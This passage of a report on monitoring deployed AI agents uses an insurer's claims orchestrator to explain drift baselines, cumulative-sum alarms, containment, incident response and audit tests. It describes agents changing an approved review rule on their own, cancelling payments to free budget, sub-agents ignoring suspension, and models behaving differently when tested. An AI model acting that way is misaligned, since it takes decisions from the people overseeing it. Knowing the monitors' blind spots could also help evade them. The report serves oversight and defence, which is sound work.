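| Accurate memories accumulate and change behaviour | Assumed |
| New tools or users change behaviour over time | Assumed, with indirect support from tests of interfaces and question order |
| One model's text changes what another does | Demonstrated in the laboratory for a single handover |
| Agents that work together drift gradually | Assumed, and illustrated by a simulation |

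The well-supported causes of drift mostly produce sudden changes, such as when an update replaces the model or a summary omits a rule. The insurer could often find such a cause by recording when each update and compaction happened and comparing those times with when the referral rate changed. There is much less evidence for the popular idea that an agent drifts gradually from its approved behaviour. Gradual drift may still occur, because none of these studies followed a deployed agent with a fixed job for months.

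## Setting a baseline and an alarm for drift

The insurer can't know in advance whether a model update, a lost instruction or something else will change its orchestrator, so it needs an alarm that works whatever the cause. It has to choose what to measure, record a baseline, find out how much an unchanged agent varies, and decide how large a departure from the baseline should trigger the alarm.

There are no standard baselines or thresholds to copy, so the insurer has to work out its own. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) collects practitioners' difficulties for NIST from 87 papers and three workshops held in 2025. It lists missing baselines and thresholds as a gap, and drift as something practitioners struggle to detect. It doesn't measure how common each difficulty is, and it recommends no thresholds.

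### Choosing what to measure

The telemetry in AG-MS.1 of the Cloud Security Alliance's draft could fill hundreds of charts. Five measures are a reasonable start:

| Measure | Insurer's value at approval | What a change could mean |
|---|---|---|
| Tool calls per claim | 6 | Fewer calls: the orchestrator may have stopped looking up policies before paying |
| Share of claims referred to staff | 10% | A fall: less caution. A rise: more work than staff can handle |
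| Requests for new permissions | None | An agent is trying to work beyond its grant |
| Depth of delegation | 1 | A sub-agent has started to delegate |
| Decisions on a fixed set of 200 old claims | 20 referred | The agent has changed, since the claims have not |

The insurer can monitor requests for new permissions and the depth of delegation without statistics. It expects no requests, and its planned topology doesn't include a second delegation, so a single exception is worth investigating. The other measures vary even when nothing is wrong.

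A company's existing security tools probably won't supply all of this. According to ExecutiveGov, a NIST workshop in May 2026 concluded that conventional monitoring of networks, devices and identities may miss changes in a model's behaviour. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists monitoring and evidence collection among areas for future work.

*Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (Boston, Hanson and colleagues, 2026) divides measures into quality (was the result right?), suitability (did the agent go about the task properly?) and efficiency (was it worth the cost?). These categories are a useful check on any list like the insurer's, which is weak on quality. The fixed set shows whether the agent decides old claims correctly, but nothing in the table shows whether today's payments were right. Rao and colleagues found the same gap more widely, because correct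 answers for live work often arrive late, cost too much or don't exist. Travellers who receive too little will complain, but those who receive too much probably won't, so the monthly sample of paid claims that staff review has to fill this gap.

Participants in the NIST workshops also warned against measuring whatever is easy to count, which for the insurer would be tool calls, and against turning a measure into a target. If the claims team had to keep referrals at 10%, it could tell the orchestrator to refer a few harmless claims each evening, and the chart would show no problem.

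Merging all the measures into a single score, as Rath did with his index, can hide a large change in one of them. In a preliminary run, Kaplan trained a model on harmful medical advice and tested it on seven kinds of behaviour. On questions about whether the model would seek more resources than its task required, the share of acceptable answers fell by about 18 percentage points. The other results diluted this change, so the overall score fell by only 2.6 points, which could easily have been chance.

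### Recording the baseline

The insurer collects 5,600 claims in four weeks. If the orchestrator refers 560 of them, the referral rate is 10%, and the true rate probably lies between 9.2% and 10.8%. After only one week, the range would be 8.4% to 11.6%. An alarm for a fall to 9% would then make little sense, because the true rate might have been 9% from the start.

The insurer should record the mix of claims as well as the rate and the agent's set-up. It will need the mix later to tell whether a change in the rate comes from the agent or from the claims it handles.

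A new system may also be faulty when the recording starts. Boston and colleagues prepared 120 bundles of accounting documents, planted errors in some, and had an early-stage auditing system process them in 220 runs. Known defects in how the system's parts fitted together hid the planted errors, so the results for faulty documents looked like those for clean ones. One defect appeared in every run, so an alarm for change would not have detected it. This was a single system with artificial documents, but the insurer would have the same problem if receipt dates had never reached its orchestrator.

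Staff should therefore check a random sample of paid claims before the insurer adopts the baseline. If they check 200 and find no wrong payments, the true error rate is probably below 1.5%. At 180 payments a day, that could still mean almost three wrong payments daily.

### How much an unchanged agent varies

Some of the variation comes from the claims. If the claims are independent, the daily count of referrals should have a standard deviation of about 4, and the insurer can check this against its 28 baseline days. If the standard deviation is actually 7, the claims are not independent, perhaps because a storm brings in dozens of similar ones at once. A threshold that assumes independence will then cause too many false alarms. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, argues that dependence is normal for deployed models, because earlier answers, user feedback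 and tool results all influence later answers.

The rest comes from the agent, which may decide the same claim differently on two occasions. Kaplan measured this kind of variation with a null test. He asked an unchanged model every question twice and compared the two sets of answers, so any difference was noise. He repeated the test for 40 combinations of model, training and settings. On the questions about seeking resources, the two sets typically differed by about 3 points. The difference looked statistically significant in 2 of the 40 cases, which is what chance alone should produce.

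Kaplan also found that the model grading the answers contributed only 2 to 16% of the noise in the comparisons he broke down. Most of the rest came from the tested models' own randomness, so adding questions improves precision more than using a better grader.

The insurer would run a null test by giving the orchestrator the same 200 old claims twice on the same day. Suppose it decides differently on 8 of them the second time. If each change is equally likely to go in either direction, the number of referrals will typically differ between runs by √8, or about 3 claims, which is 1.4 percentage points. Kaplan's rule is that a test can detect a change of 2.8 times this figure in four cases out of five. For the insurer, that is a change of about 4 points, so the test could detect a fall from 10% to 6% but not one to 9%. To detect a fall of 2 points, the insurer would need four times as many claims.

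### The cumulative-sum test

Claims arrive one at a time, and the insurer wants an alarm as soon as there is enough evidence. The simplest method is a daily limit. Boston and colleagues flag most results more than two standard deviations from the average, which for the insurer means a day with 11 or fewer referrals. An unchanged orchestrator would have such a day about once every two months. If its referral rate fell to 5%, the alarm would usually go off within a day or two.

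But a daily limit applies to each day separately. Three weeks with exactly 16 referrals a day would never trigger it, although an unchanged orchestrator would be extremely unlikely to produce such a run.

The cumulative-sum test adds up the evidence instead. Xie recommends treating the monitoring of language models as this kind of problem, in which a statistician watches a sequence for the moment when its behaviour changes. The field goes back to a 1954 paper by E. S. Page. The test keeps a running score S, which it updates after every claim:

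Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + ln(p₁(xₜ) / p₀(xₜ)))

Here xₜ is the decision on claim number t, p₀ is the probability of that decision at the approved rate, and p₁ is its probability after the change that the insurer wants to detect. A decision that is more likely after the change raises the score S, and one that is less likely lowers it. The score never falls below zero, so months of normal behaviour can't lower it so far that a later change is hidden. The alarm goes off when S exceeds a threshold h.

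Suppose the insurer wants to detect a fall in referrals from 10% to 5% and sets h at 9:

| Decision | Probability at 10% | Probability at 5% | Added to S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not referred | 0.90 | 0.95 | ln(0.95/0.90) = +0.054 |
| Referred | 0.10 | 0.05 | ln(0.05/0.10) = −0.693 |

Each referral lowers the score by about as much as 13 unreferred claims raise it. At the approved referral rate of 10%, there are only 9 unreferred claims per referral, so the score keeps returning to zero, but at 5% there are 19, so it climbs. A day with 190 unreferred claims and 10 referrals adds 3.3 points, so the score passes 9 on the third such day.

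More precisely, at a 5% rate the score rises by an average of 0.0167 per claim, so it takes about 540 claims, or 2.7 days, to rise by 9. This slightly overstates the delay because it ignores the fact that the score can't fall below zero.

False alarms are at least eʰ claims apart on average. With h at 9, that is about 8,100 claims, or 40 days. A closer calculation for these two rates gives a much longer average gap of roughly half a million claims, or nearly seven years. But both figures assume independent claims and a true rate of exactly 10%, so the insurer shouldn't rely on either. It can run the test on past records from a period when the agent was working properly, count the alarms, and adjust h.

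Smaller changes take much longer to detect. The table assumes that the insurer tunes the test to each new rate and keeps h at 9. The last column shows how many claims would have gone to staff at the old rate but did not.

| New referral rate | Claims until the alarm | Days | Reviews missed by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 180 | 0.9 | 14 |
| 5% | 540 | 2.7 | 27 |
| 7% | 1,630 | 8.1 | 49 |
| 8% | 3,800 | 19 | 76 |
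| 9% | 15,700 | 79 | 157 |

A fall to 9% therefore leads to more missed reviews before the alarm than a fall to 2%, because it goes undetected for much longer. Whether 157 missed reviews matter depends on how many of those claims were false, which the insurer can learn only from the staff's sample.

The choice of p₁ affects how quickly the test detects a change. With p₁ at 5%, the score tends to climb only when the true rate is below about 7.2%. If the orchestrator settled at 8%, only a chance run of unreferred claims would set off the alarm, after a little over a month on average. A second test on the same data, tuned to 8%, would take 19 days. The insurer also needs a test for increases. With the same threshold, a test tuned to 20% would detect a doubling of referrals in about a day, before the extra work overwhelmed the staff.

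### Hundreds of charts

An organisation with 50 agents and five charts for each has 250 charts. If each chart received 200 cases a day and gave a false alarm every 40 days, the organisation would get about six false alarms a day. Six is an upper limit, because 40 days is the guaranteed minimum. Charts that behaved like the insurer's in the closer calculation would produce about one false alarm every ten days in total. But charts built on a poor baseline or on dependent cases could bring the number much closer to six a day, and staff who have to investigate that many false alarms will soon start ignoring the charts.

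To guarantee an average of 40 days between false alarms across all 250 charts together, the organisation would have to raise the threshold h from 9 to about 14.5. Detecting a fall from 10% to 5% would then take about 870 claims instead of 540, or 4.3 days instead of 2.7. This delay is acceptable unless the agent can do serious damage in the extra day and a half, in which case a hard limit in the payment gateway is better protection than any chart.

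### Live work or fixed tests

A chart of live referrals takes little effort and covers the agent's real work, but it can't show whether a shift comes from the agent or from the claims. Repeating a fixed test removes that problem.

Kaplan's procedure is a careful way to do this. For two of his three subjects he wrote 30 questions, each in six wordings. He counts all six wordings of a question as one piece of evidence, because a model tends to answer them alike. The insurer should group its near-identical old claims in the same way, since six such claims for a late suitcase provide little more evidence than one.

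With 30 questions, Kaplan could detect changes of about 3 points in a model that gave the acceptable answer 95% of the time, and changes of 6.5 to 11 points in models whose answers varied more. But a score close to 100% leaves almost no room to show an improvement. Similarly, if the insurer's old claims were all so simple that the orchestrator never referred any, the insurer would not notice if the orchestrator became more lenient, so the set needs plenty of borderline claims.

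The test set-up also has to stay the same. Kaplan's readings of an unchanged model differed by up to about 3 points between servers. The insurer should use the same reasoning setting as in live work and start every test from a saved copy of the orchestrator's memory, so that the orchestrator can't look up what it decided in the previous test.

A fixed test misses anything that happens only in live work. If the orchestrator loses an instruction every afternoon when its software summarises the day's record, a test in a fresh session would not detect the loss. Kaplan's precise figures are also weaker evidence for fixed tests of agents than they may seem, because he measured neither working agents nor a provider's updates.

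The two methods are most useful together:

| Live referral rate | Fixed test | Where to look first |
|---|---|---|
| Falls | Falls | The model, its standing instructions or its tools |
| Falls | No change | The mix of claims, then lost instructions and stored memories |
| No change | Falls | A change in the claims that is hiding a change in the agent |

A result of "no change" does not rule out a small shift in the agent. With 200 old claims, the test can detect only changes of 4 points or more, so a smaller shift could still explain a fall in live referrals.

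### Agents that recognise a test

Fixed tests are also weaker if the agent can tell it is being tested. Rao and colleagues list this as a barrier to monitoring because some systems seem to act differently when someone is watching.

Kaplan looked for signs that the models behaved differently because they recognised a test. Two AI judges rated his questions 6 out of 7 for how much they resembled a test, but the most test-like questions showed neither more nor less drift than the others. In the experiment where the models mentioned being tested most often, on 75% of questions, their behaviour did not change at all. These results offer some reassurance about accidental drift, but they don't rule out a model deliberately hiding a change, which Kaplan did not test.

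The insurer's old claims are real documents, so they should look less artificial than questions written for a study. Their dates could still reveal that they are tests, so the insurer could move the dates forward. It could then mix a few old claims into each day's work and have the payment gateway withhold the money. The insurer would need to identify the test claims only to the gateway, and would have to leave them out of its live charts.

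Even so, a test of this kind may not keep working. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) describes many monitoring techniques as new, with poorly understood limits, and warns that some of the most useful could get worse as AI develops.

### Counts or text-similarity scores

Some tools measure drift by comparing texts instead of counting actions. *Nautilus Compass* (Wang, 2026) describes one for programming agents. The tool uses a model that converts each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. It compares each message from the user with short descriptions of good working habits, such as testing that a website works after an update, and bad ones, such as assuming that it does. If the message is closer to the bad habits, the tool adds a warning to the agent's context.

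Wang tested the tool on 100 messages he had written himself, half of them examples of bad habits. He measured success by how often the tool gave a randomly chosen bad message a worse score than a randomly chosen good one, so guessing would score 0.5.

| Version | Score |
|---|---|
| Descriptions written as general principles | 0.51 |
| Descriptions rewritten as concrete actions | 0.79 |
| A different model for comparing the texts | 0.84 |
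| Ten more bad habits, based on messages it had misjudged | 0.92 |
| For comparison: a search for keywords | 0.62 |
| For comparison: generic descriptions of bad behaviour | 0.75 |

The wording of the descriptions made the largest difference. Wang acknowledges that he used errors on these same messages to improve the descriptions, so the 0.92 is not a fair estimate of accuracy. He reports 0.83 for messages from real sessions in the abstract, but writes in the body of the paper that those results are still to come. Until he publishes them, neither figure shows how well the tool would work elsewhere.

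The larger problem for the insurer is that the tool scores what the user writes, not what the agent does. The claims manager writes "Settle today's claims" every morning, so the score would stay the same while referrals fell from 10% to 4%.

The warnings also had little effect on the agents. Wang gave six models 20 risky requests each, with and without a warning. The overall average rating for safe behaviour rose from 0.83 to 0.84 with the warning, which could be chance. Of the four kinds of behaviour, only resistance to inventing earlier agreements showed a statistically significant improvement, from 0.80 to 0.87.

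Wang did not compare his scores with counts of actions, so there is no direct evidence on which method detects drift sooner. Counts are still the better choice for the insurer's main alarm. Anyone can check that the orchestrator referred 12 claims yesterday, and the insurer can calculate how often chance would produce such a number. Text comparison could help with things that are hard to count, such as the reasons the orchestrator gives for its decisions. The insurer could also run a cumulative-sum test on the resulting scores, after measuring how much they vary for an unchanged agent.

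### Seasons and moving baselines

Even a well-tuned chart can give a false alarm for drift when the mix of claims changes. Suppose the orchestrator refers 5% of luggage claims and 30% of medical ones. If 80% of claims are for luggage and the rest are medical, the overall rate is 10%. If the luggage share rises to 95% in summer, the overall rate falls to 6.25%, although the orchestrator treats each type as before. The test for a fall to 5% would sound the alarm after about six days.

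The insurer can avoid this by giving each type of claim its own baseline. In the formula, p₀ can be 5% for a luggage claim and 30% for a medical one, with p₁ set at half of each. A change in the mix of claims then doesn't affect the alarm. This only works for types that appeared often enough in the baseline period. If the insurer started to cover cancelled concerts, it would first have to record a baseline for those claims.

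Updating the baseline automatically can hide the change the insurer is looking for. Suppose referrals fall gradually from 10% to 4% over 120 days, and the software compares each day with the average of the previous 30. Each day's rate would be only about 0.8 points below that average, a difference of one or two referrals. Normal daily variation is 4, so a daily limit would rarely trigger an alarm. With the original baseline, the cumulative-sum test for a fall to 5% would raise the alarm after about ten weeks, when the rate had dropped to roughly 6.5%.

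Boston and colleagues compare each run with an average that excludes it, so that one very odd run can't distort the average and look normal as a result. This is only a partial safeguard because it doesn't help against slow drift, where all the recent runs have moved together.

A baseline will eventually need to change. Xie cites work by Helm and colleagues on charts for groups of agents, where a fixed baseline may be inadequate because the agents learn or their inputs adapt to them. The insurer could keep a moving average to spot sudden jumps, and a separate baseline that changes only when the claims manager approves a new one. She should compare each proposed baseline with both the first and the current one. Otherwise she might approve 9%, then 8%, then 7%, and end up at 4% without ever agreeing to a large change.

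## Responding to a broken chain or a drift alarm

After an alarm, the insurer has to limit the damage, keep the evidence, find the cause, decide what to do with the agent, and restart the work. It should follow this order because a hasty step can ruin a later one. If an engineer restarts the orchestrator to stop a fraud, its working context is lost, along with any hidden instruction that might have explained the fraud. To avoid this, the insurer can first have the payment gateway refuse the agents' requests, then copy the agents' state before shutting them down.

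### What software can do and what needs a person

Participants in a May 2026 NIST workshop warned that agent failures may unfold faster than people can respond, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. A hijacked payment agent could use up the insurer's daily limit with 40 transfers of €500 before anyone reached the claims manager by phone. Software therefore has to respond first, and the insurer has to decide beforehand what it will do. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) recommends a written policy with responses to defined scenarios, and infrastructure that enforces the policy automatically.

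| Step | What software can do | What needs a person |
|---|---|---|
| Limit the damage | Refuse the agent's payments or lower its limit | Lift the restriction |
| Keep the evidence | Copy logs, tokens, memory and context, and suspend routine deletion | Decide who may read the medical documents among them |
| Find the cause | Repeat the fixed test and list recent updates | Judge which explanation fits |
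| Decide | Nothing | Approve the new behaviour, correct it or retire the agent |
| Restart | Check that limits, logs and alarms work | Accept the remaining risk and issue a new grant |

The policy should also cover failures of the monitoring itself. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that the agencies want shutdown policies for monitor outages and tampering as well as for unintended activity. If the insurer's gateway log stopped recording at 11:00, nobody could show whether the agents were working normally after that.

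The insurer's staff need instructions for settling claims without the agents. AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, advises its customers to write a manual procedure for each critical process, store it somewhere that doesn't depend on the agents, and keep offline copies.

### The cost of a wrong stop

Suppose an alarm stops all payments, and staff take four hours to find that nothing was wrong. The agents would have paid about 72 claims in that time. If staff settle these by hand at 15 minutes each and €40 an hour, the false alarm adds 18 hours of work, which costs €720. Some travellers also wait longer for their money.

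An automatic stop is worth this cost if

p × L > C

where p is the probability that the alarm is genuine, L is the loss the stop would then prevent, and C is the cost of stopping. If an unknown agent is using the payment agent's token, L could be whatever remains of the daily limit, about €16,000 at 10:00. The stop is then worthwhile if p is above 4.5%, so the insurer should stop payments even if nine in ten such alarms are false.

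An immediate stop is harder to justify for drift. Suppose the referral rate falls from 10% to 4% and the insurer loses €333 a day on false claims that staff would have caught. A four-hour stop would save about €133, less than €720, even if the alarm is certain to be genuine. A drift alarm should therefore start a milder response, such as sending the larger claims to staff. If an agent's errors could injure someone, L would be much larger and an immediate stop would be easier to justify.

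Nakrani argues in an online book that staff hesitate to use a switch that can only stop everything, and that a good switch can stop a single task or tool. He also distinguishes a hard stop, which suits runaway costs or data theft, from a graceful one, which lets the agent finish cleanly. If the payment agent had just sent a transfer but not yet marked the claim as paid, a hard stop could lead staff to pay it again. After a hard stop, they should compare the open claims with the gateway's log before paying any by hand.

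### Withdrawing authority along the chain

When an attacker takes over an ordinary computer, the usual response is to disconnect it from the network. On 2 November, NIST published Internal Report 8621 on the May workshop. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*, participants found that disconnecting a machine may not contain an agent, because the agent can reach several tools and connected services. The report identifies "authorization-scoped containment", which limits what the agent may do rather than isolating one machine, as needing more attention. It isn't yet an established method with published results.

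The insurer could withdraw the orchestrator's authority to have claims paid but still let it read the claim files, so it could go on sorting documents for staff. If the suspected harm was a leak of medical certificates, the insurer would have to withdraw the permission to read files first.

Withdrawing the orchestrator's grant stops the payment agent only if the gateway checks the whole chain, not just the payment agent's own token. The Eurasia Review opinion piece *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI* illustrates the danger with a hypothetical case in which an operator suspends a military logistics system. The main screen shows the order as acknowledged, but a sub-agent keeps issuing changes through a separate service.

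Every token in the chain carries the grant number, so the insurer can block them all by having the gateway, the claim-file system and the authorization server refuse number 2026-11-02-A. Staff would then use the inventory to find the sub-agents that are still running and shut them down, because an agent without a valid token can still hold documents or send messages. They should check the gateway's log to confirm that everything has stopped, rather than rely on the orchestrator's report. When work resumes, the manager should issue a grant with a new number, so that forgotten copies of the old tokens remain useless.

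Short-lived tokens limit the damage if one system doesn't receive the revocation. At the agents' normal pace, a payment token cancelled at noon but usable until 18:00 would allow another 108 payments, worth about €12,000. A 15-minute token would allow four or five, worth about €500. A thief could make payments faster, so the gateway's limits still matter. Short lifetimes also help only if the authorization server stops renewing the tokens, because otherwise the payment agent would collect a new one every 15 minutes.

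### Keys held with outside services

Some credentials are outside the chain. Suppose the document-reading agent calls an outside translation service using a key that the service issued to the insurer. The service checks the key against its own customer list and has no record of the claims manager's grant. Only the service can cancel the key, usually at the account holder's request.

Lebanon24's *تحذير أميركي.. ماذا لو خرج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة؟* describes a recent leak of keys, taken from an article sponsored by BeyondTrust, which sells identity security. OpenCode told some users of its hosted service that their keys for providers such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had been exposed. It said 1.4% of users were affected and the first leak occurred on 17 October. Users reported unauthorised charges of several hundred dollars to $1,700 in a single night. Deleting a key from OpenCode would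 not have stopped the charges, because the providers would still have accepted any copy. Each account holder had to cancel the key with the provider that issued it, and some may not have known about the leak.

Even an organisation that knows about a leak may need time to replace its keys. In May 2026, a reporter alerted CISA, the US cyber security agency, to internal cloud keys in a public code repository. A researcher had already sent nine emails about the leak without getting an answer. Help Net Security's *CISA folds its own hard-won lessons into coordinated vulnerability disclosure guidance* (2026) reports that CISA had no response plan for cloud incidents and had to write one during the response. Replacing the keys took longer than expected because CISA's systems were connected to many partners' systems.

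Saul (2026), who manages AWS's customer incident response team, recommends listing every key, service account and delegation token before an incident. He also advises working out what the organisation can isolate without interrupting its business, and what doing nothing would cost. For each key to an outside service, the insurer's list should name the issuer, the account holder and an emergency contact. The insurer could reduce the problem further by keeping these keys in a gateway that calls the outside service for the agents, so that the agents never hold keys they could leak.

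### Evidence and repeated trials

National Law Review lists the evidence that the US agencies want organisations to preserve, including model weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves), test environments, network logs, and tool calls that the system rejected. Rejected calls show what an agent tried to do. If the payment agent requested €650, €550 and then €500, the successful €500 payment alone would look ordinary.

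The insurer can't preserve the weights of a model it rents. ExecutiveGov reports that model providers and other vendors may control the technical records an investigator needs. It also reports that workshop participants wanted contracts to cover evidence, audit rights and notification. The insurer should negotiate these terms before it signs the contract, since it will have less influence after an incident.

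Keeping evidence can also conflict with privacy. MeriTalk notes that prompts, outputs and records of tool use may contain sensitive information. A full copy of the orchestrator's context might include dozens of medical certificates. The insurer could store the copy under separate access controls and give investigators only the claims they need.

An investigator may be unable to reproduce an incident even with complete evidence, because an agent can act differently on the same input. Suppose a hidden instruction in a receipt makes the orchestrator pay the wrong account in one of every 20 attempts on average. An investigator who replayed the receipt ten times would have about a 60% chance of seeing no wrong payment, and would need 59 replays for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. A few harmless replays are therefore weak evidence that the receipt was harmless.

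The replay should start from the saved context and memory and use the same model version, while the gateway withholds any money. To compare two possible causes, the investigator could remove the suspicious sentence from half the replays. The agencies also recommend having people verify the key facts and models from a different family cross-check them. Agreement between two versions of the same model would be less convincing, because they may make the same mistake.

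### The US agencies' key practices and their critics

NIST, the National Security Agency and CISA published their ten practices on 16 October 2026. The practices are voluntary and cover five stages:

- Prepare: build technical controls (1) and get people and procedures ready (2).
- Detect: monitor for unexpected activity (3) and test and protect the monitors (4).
- Respond: collect and analyse evidence (5) and shut down undesired activity (6).
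- Recover: verify containment before agents resume work (7).
- Report: coordinate with affected parties (8), notify the government (9) and share information publicly (10).

Under the agencies' definition, a control incident occurs when an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. These may be explicit or implicit, and are meant to define the agent's task or ensure human oversight. Unlike an ordinary cyber security incident, which targets a system or its information, a control incident originates with the agent. The agencies' examples include unauthorised financial transactions. A near-miss is an event that presented a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident but did not become one.

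The insurer would have a control incident if the payment agent cancelled another traveller's payment to free some of the daily budget, and probably a near-miss if the gateway blocked the attempt. A fall in referrals is harder to classify, because each payment may be within the limits even though fewer claims receive the human oversight that the manager intended.

The definition excludes actions that an adversary directed, such as a payment an agent makes because of an instruction hidden in a receipt. In a footnote, NIST, NSA and CISA also exclude actions by a model with a deliberate backdoor.

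BeyondTrust's expert objects that this distinction is hard to apply because the agent's intent is often unknown at the time of the incident. According to Lebanon24, he argues that an investigator can examine an identity, its permissions and a record of its actions, and so should first ask whose credentials were used. This is a strong objection to using the definition during the first hour. At 10:05, the insurer may know only that €480 went to an unfamiliar account. It should refuse further payments and save the evidence, whatever the cause.

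The distinction is more useful later, during the investigation. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* points out that different causes may require different investigations even when the result looks the same. If a traveller planted the instruction, the insurer should search for other receipts with the same text. If the agent acted on its own, the insurer should look at other agents that use the same model.

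The agencies' monitoring advice covers the model, the software around it, the host machine and the network. Parnes objects that these layers leave out identity records, which show which credentials exist, who issued them and where they were used. If a thief used a copy of the payment agent's token from another machine, the agent's own telemetry would look normal, but the authorization server's records could show that the agent had not requested the payment.

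The omission is only partial, because the agencies recommend limiting agents' access and revoking credentials an agent has obtained. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* notes that they also refer to a separate NIST report on protecting identity tokens. Both critics work for security vendors with an interest in the subject, but their point still holds for the insurer, which should add the authorization server's log to the four layers.

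### Legitimate adaptation or unapproved change

When a drift alarm sounds, the insurer should first use the separate baselines for each type of claim to rule out a change in the mix of claims. It should then check the change log. An approved instruction explains the alarm only if its effect is about as large as the claims manager expected. For example, an instruction expected to cut referrals by two a day does not explain a drop of twelve.

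The difficult case is a sensible change that nobody approved. Suppose the orchestrator has stopped referring undated receipts from one airline because reviewers always accepted them. The insurer could run the approved version alongside the current one and have staff review the claims that only the approved version would have referred. If there were about 15 a day, including a few that differ by chance, staff would have 60 after four days. If all 60 payments were correct, the true error rate among such claims is probably below 5%.

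That result would give the manager a good reason to approve the new behaviour, but it would not count as approval. She had decided that a person should see undated receipts, and the orchestrator had no authority to change that rule, even if its judgement was good. The old rule should apply until she decides. If she accepts the change, she should record it as a written rule with its own baseline, so that the orchestrator doesn't extend the exception to other airlines.

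### Choosing a remedy

| Remedy | When it fits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Restore an earlier state | A model update or a stored note caused the change | The old version may no longer be available, and the cause may return |
| Change the instructions | A rule is missing or ambiguous | The agent may lose or ignore the new wording |
| Narrow the scope | The cause is unknown and losses depend on the amount | Decisions within the smaller scope may still be wrong |
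| Demand more human approval | Staff can recognise the errors | It takes staff time, and approval can become a formality |
| Retire the agent | The fault keeps returning or nobody can explain it | People or another system must take over the work |

Failure First, a site that classifies recovery methods, lists a reset to a known-safe baseline as a response to drift. The reset has to cover the whole chain. The trade site NHIMG warns that restoring only the orchestrator can leave its sub-agents in an inconsistent state, and that long-lived memory may contain material corrupted before the incident. If the insurer restored Monday's orchestrator but kept Wednesday's list of paid claims, their records of which claims were still open would conflict. The record of payments should stay current, because the payments were made.

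Suppose the insurer's referral rate falls from 10% to 4%. The cumulative-sum test described earlier would raise the alarm after about 370 claims, or just under two days. The insurer keeps the agents running, but the gateway lowers the limit for automatic payments from €500 to €250. If about 20 claims a day exceed the new limit, staff have roughly five more hours of work a day. The lower limit reduces the largest losses but doesn't restore the missing referrals, since a doubtful claim can be small.

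Staff then repeat the fixed test, and the orchestrator refers 19 of the 200 old claims, close to the original 20. The mix of live claims hasn't changed. By the fifth day, staff notice that 20 of the 40 referrals since the fall came before 10:00, although only a fifth of the claims did. They find in the change log that a software update now makes the orchestrator summarise its context at about 10:00. The saved summaries lack the sentence "Refer any receipt without a date."

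In this case, restoring an earlier copy of the orchestrator's memory would help only until the next summary. Putting the rule in the standing instructions would be better, because the software doesn't summarise them. Having ordinary software refer every undated receipt would be even safer, because the rule would then not depend on the orchestrator's context.

If the orchestrator had instead referred only 8 of the old claims, that would suggest a change in the model, its instructions or its tools. If the provider had replaced the model but still offered the old version, the insurer could go back to it while testing the new one. If the old version was no longer available, the insurer would have to treat the new one as a new agent and approve it again. If staff found no cause, they could keep the lower limit and review more claims for a few weeks. If the extra reviews cost more than the agents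 save, the insurer would do better to retire the orchestrator.

### Repairing the harm and restarting

Correcting the agent does not correct the claims it has already decided. Vanlightly's *Remediation* argues that repair has to extend beyond the agent. The last time the cumulative-sum test's score was zero is a good estimate of when the change began, so the insurer should review payments from that point, not from the alarm. By the time of the alarm, about 22 claims would have missed a review. Staff can pay travellers who received too little, but they may have to ask the bank or the recipient to return wrong payments. AWS recommends planning such "compensating transactions" in advance.

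Before the agents resume full service, the agencies want the operator to rebuild from verified versions and check that the monitors, logs, permissions and shutdown mechanisms work. The operator should also confirm that the new controls would have caught the incident, perhaps by replaying it. The insurer could run the agents through a past day's claims and check that every undated receipt now reaches a person, even after several summaries.

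The claims manager should record what she decided and which risks she accepted. The second Eurasia Review piece suggests useful headings for this record: the agent's assignment, the boundary it crossed, the evidence, the containment and the effects. She would then restore the €500 limit under a new grant, and staff would reset the cumulative-sum score to zero so the old evidence didn't set off another alarm.

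The referral count on the first full day is a fairly good sign of whether the remedy worked. An orchestrator that refers 10% of claims reaches 14 or more referrals on about 94% of days, while one still at 4% does so on about 3%.

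## Testing the controls and meeting legal duties

An auditor has to decide whether every payment the insurer's agents make can be traced to a valid grant of authority, and whether the insurer would notice soon enough if an agent's behaviour changed. There may be no past incidents to examine, so the auditor needs records of ordinary days and tests in which someone deliberately breaks the rules.

### Evidence to ask for

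IAPP, a professional body for privacy specialists, warns that companies often point to an organisational chart as proof of human oversight. It asks them instead to name the reviewer, specify what that person may decide, what triggers an intervention and how issues are escalated, and provide a record of what happens when the system behaves abnormally. The auditor can ask for equally specific evidence about delegation and drift.

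| Evidence | What the auditor does with it | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| A sample of payments | Traces each one through the agents to the claims manager | A step that appears only in an agent's own log |
| Planned and actual delegation graphs | Redraws the actual graph from the authorization server's records | Someone changed the plan after the delegation |
| The baseline record | Recalculates the referral rate from the original claims | A newer baseline that the manager never approved |
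| The alarm history | Follows each alarm to a cause, a decision and a name | Staff closed an alarm without giving a cause |

The auditor should pick the payments at random from the bank's statement, which includes any that bypassed the gateway.

A year without alarms may mean that the orchestrator was stable or that the alarm was broken. The auditor can rerun the cumulative-sum test on the stored claims to see whether it gives the same result, but a seeded test gives stronger evidence.

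### Seeded tests

In a seeded test, testers introduce a fault deliberately and record whether the control catches it. The insurer would build a copy of its system with the same software, rules and limits, but connect it to a dummy bank. To test the chain checks, testers could try six kinds of violation:

- a €1,000 payment token under a €500 grant
- a token valid until 20:00 under a grant that ends at 18:00
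- a helper agent started by the payment agent
- a grant from the document-reading agent to the payment agent
- a payment under a grant that the manager has withdrawn
- a series of valid payments that add up to more than €20,000

They should mix in permitted requests, since a gateway that refused everything would otherwise get a perfect score.

To test the drift alarm, the insurer could replay old claims with the orchestrator's recorded decisions and, from a random point onwards, change half of the referrals to approvals. This would cut the referral rate from 10% to 5%, and the alarm should go off after about 540 claims on average. If the claims are independent, about one trial in 20 should take more than 900 claims, or four and a half days, and fewer than one in 100 should take more than a week. The insurer could therefore count a trial as a miss if a week passes without an alarm. It could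 also replay claims with the decisions unchanged to measure how often the alarm goes off falsely.

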